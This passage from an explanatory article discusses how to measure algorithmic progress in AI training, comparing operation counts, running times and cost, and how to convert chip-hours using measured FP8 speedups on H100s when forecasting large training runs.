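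The three numbers measure different things. The 52 is a ratio of running times, the 4 is a ratio of coding speeds, and the 2 is a ratio of rates of progress. Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also spend time choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. A doubled rate of progress compounds every year, unlike the one-time gain from a faster program. If effective compute were growing by a factor of 3 a year, doubling the rate of progress would raise that to a factor of 9.

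### Which measure suits which forecast?

Forecasting the date and cost of a particular run requires a measured speed. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s at 3 dollars an hour each. An analyst who assumes 40% utilisation of the FP8 peak would expect the run to take 14.6 days and cost 105 million dollars. If the analyst instead starts from 40% of the BF16 peak and applies a delivered FP8 speedup of 1.3, the estimate rises to 22.5 days and 162 million dollars. Both estimates need the operation count, but the analyst can't determine from it which speed to expect.

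Measured time is also the better choice for asking how far AI could advance with hardware frozen, as in forecasts of a *software intelligence explosion*, where AI systems improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. Every gain in speed on the existing chips counts, and with no hardware growth, none can be counted twice. The possible gains from higher utilisation and lower precision are also smaller than on new chips. An H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so a BF16 job at 40% utilisation could speed up by at most a factor of 2.5 from utilisation and 2 from FP8, or 5 in total. Sustained growth would have to come from needing fewer operations.

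Epoch AI explains that such an explosion requires each increase in research effort to produce a more than proportional increase in software progress. A faster program could speed up the start by allowing more experiments on the same chips, but it couldn't keep the process going once utilisation approached its limit. Even here, forecasters should keep the two parts of a time-based multiplier separate, because only utilisation has a known ceiling.

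For trends over a decade or more, operation counts are more useful than measured time. No single chip was in normal use throughout the period, and the choice of reference chip can greatly change the result. Parker Whitfill's comparison on fixed modern hardware attributed a far larger factor to faster execution than Gundlach's comparison of the actual machines did, although their estimates of the fall in operations nearly agreed. A forecaster can use recent measurements of utilisation to convert the long-run trend in operations into time.

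### Combining the two measures

The simplest compromise is for developers to publish both the ratio of operations and the ratio of running times on stated hardware. Dividing one by the other gives the change in execution speed. Speedrun entrants already publish their programs and times, so others can estimate the operations. Publishing both ratios adds little work for new experiments but can't recover timings that nobody recorded.

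Another option is to report the cost of reaching a fixed quality. This includes the cost of idle chips, conversion work and every other delay, and it is the figure companies budget for. But cost also changes for reasons unrelated to methods. If the rent for an H100 falls from $3 to $2 an hour, training costs a third less even if nobody changes the program. Cost is therefore more useful for forecasting what a budget will buy than for forecasts that multiply separate hardware and software trends.

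A third approach keeps the operation-based multiplier and converts chip-hours into operations with a measured speedup:

**effective compute = chip-hours × operations per chip-hour measured in BF16 × delivered speedup of the format × multiplier from operations**

FP8 training usually gives a speedup of 1.2 to 1.5 times, a range with a geometric midpoint of about 1.34. Using 1.34 in a forecast would make the result at most 12% too high or too low, equivalent to just over a month of growth at 3 times a year. Using the nominal factor of 2 would make it 33% to 67% too high.

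The conversion factor has to come from a job similar to the one being forecast. In PyTorch's test of DeepSeek-V3, where only the routed experts used MXFP8, the speedup was 1.07, so a factor of 1.34 would overstate the computation by 25%. Forecasters also have to measure the factor again for each chip generation and each format. Even so, using a conversion factor is the most practical of these options for forecasting large training runs, because it works with existing estimates of algorithmic progress and replaces an assumption about peak throughput with a measurement.
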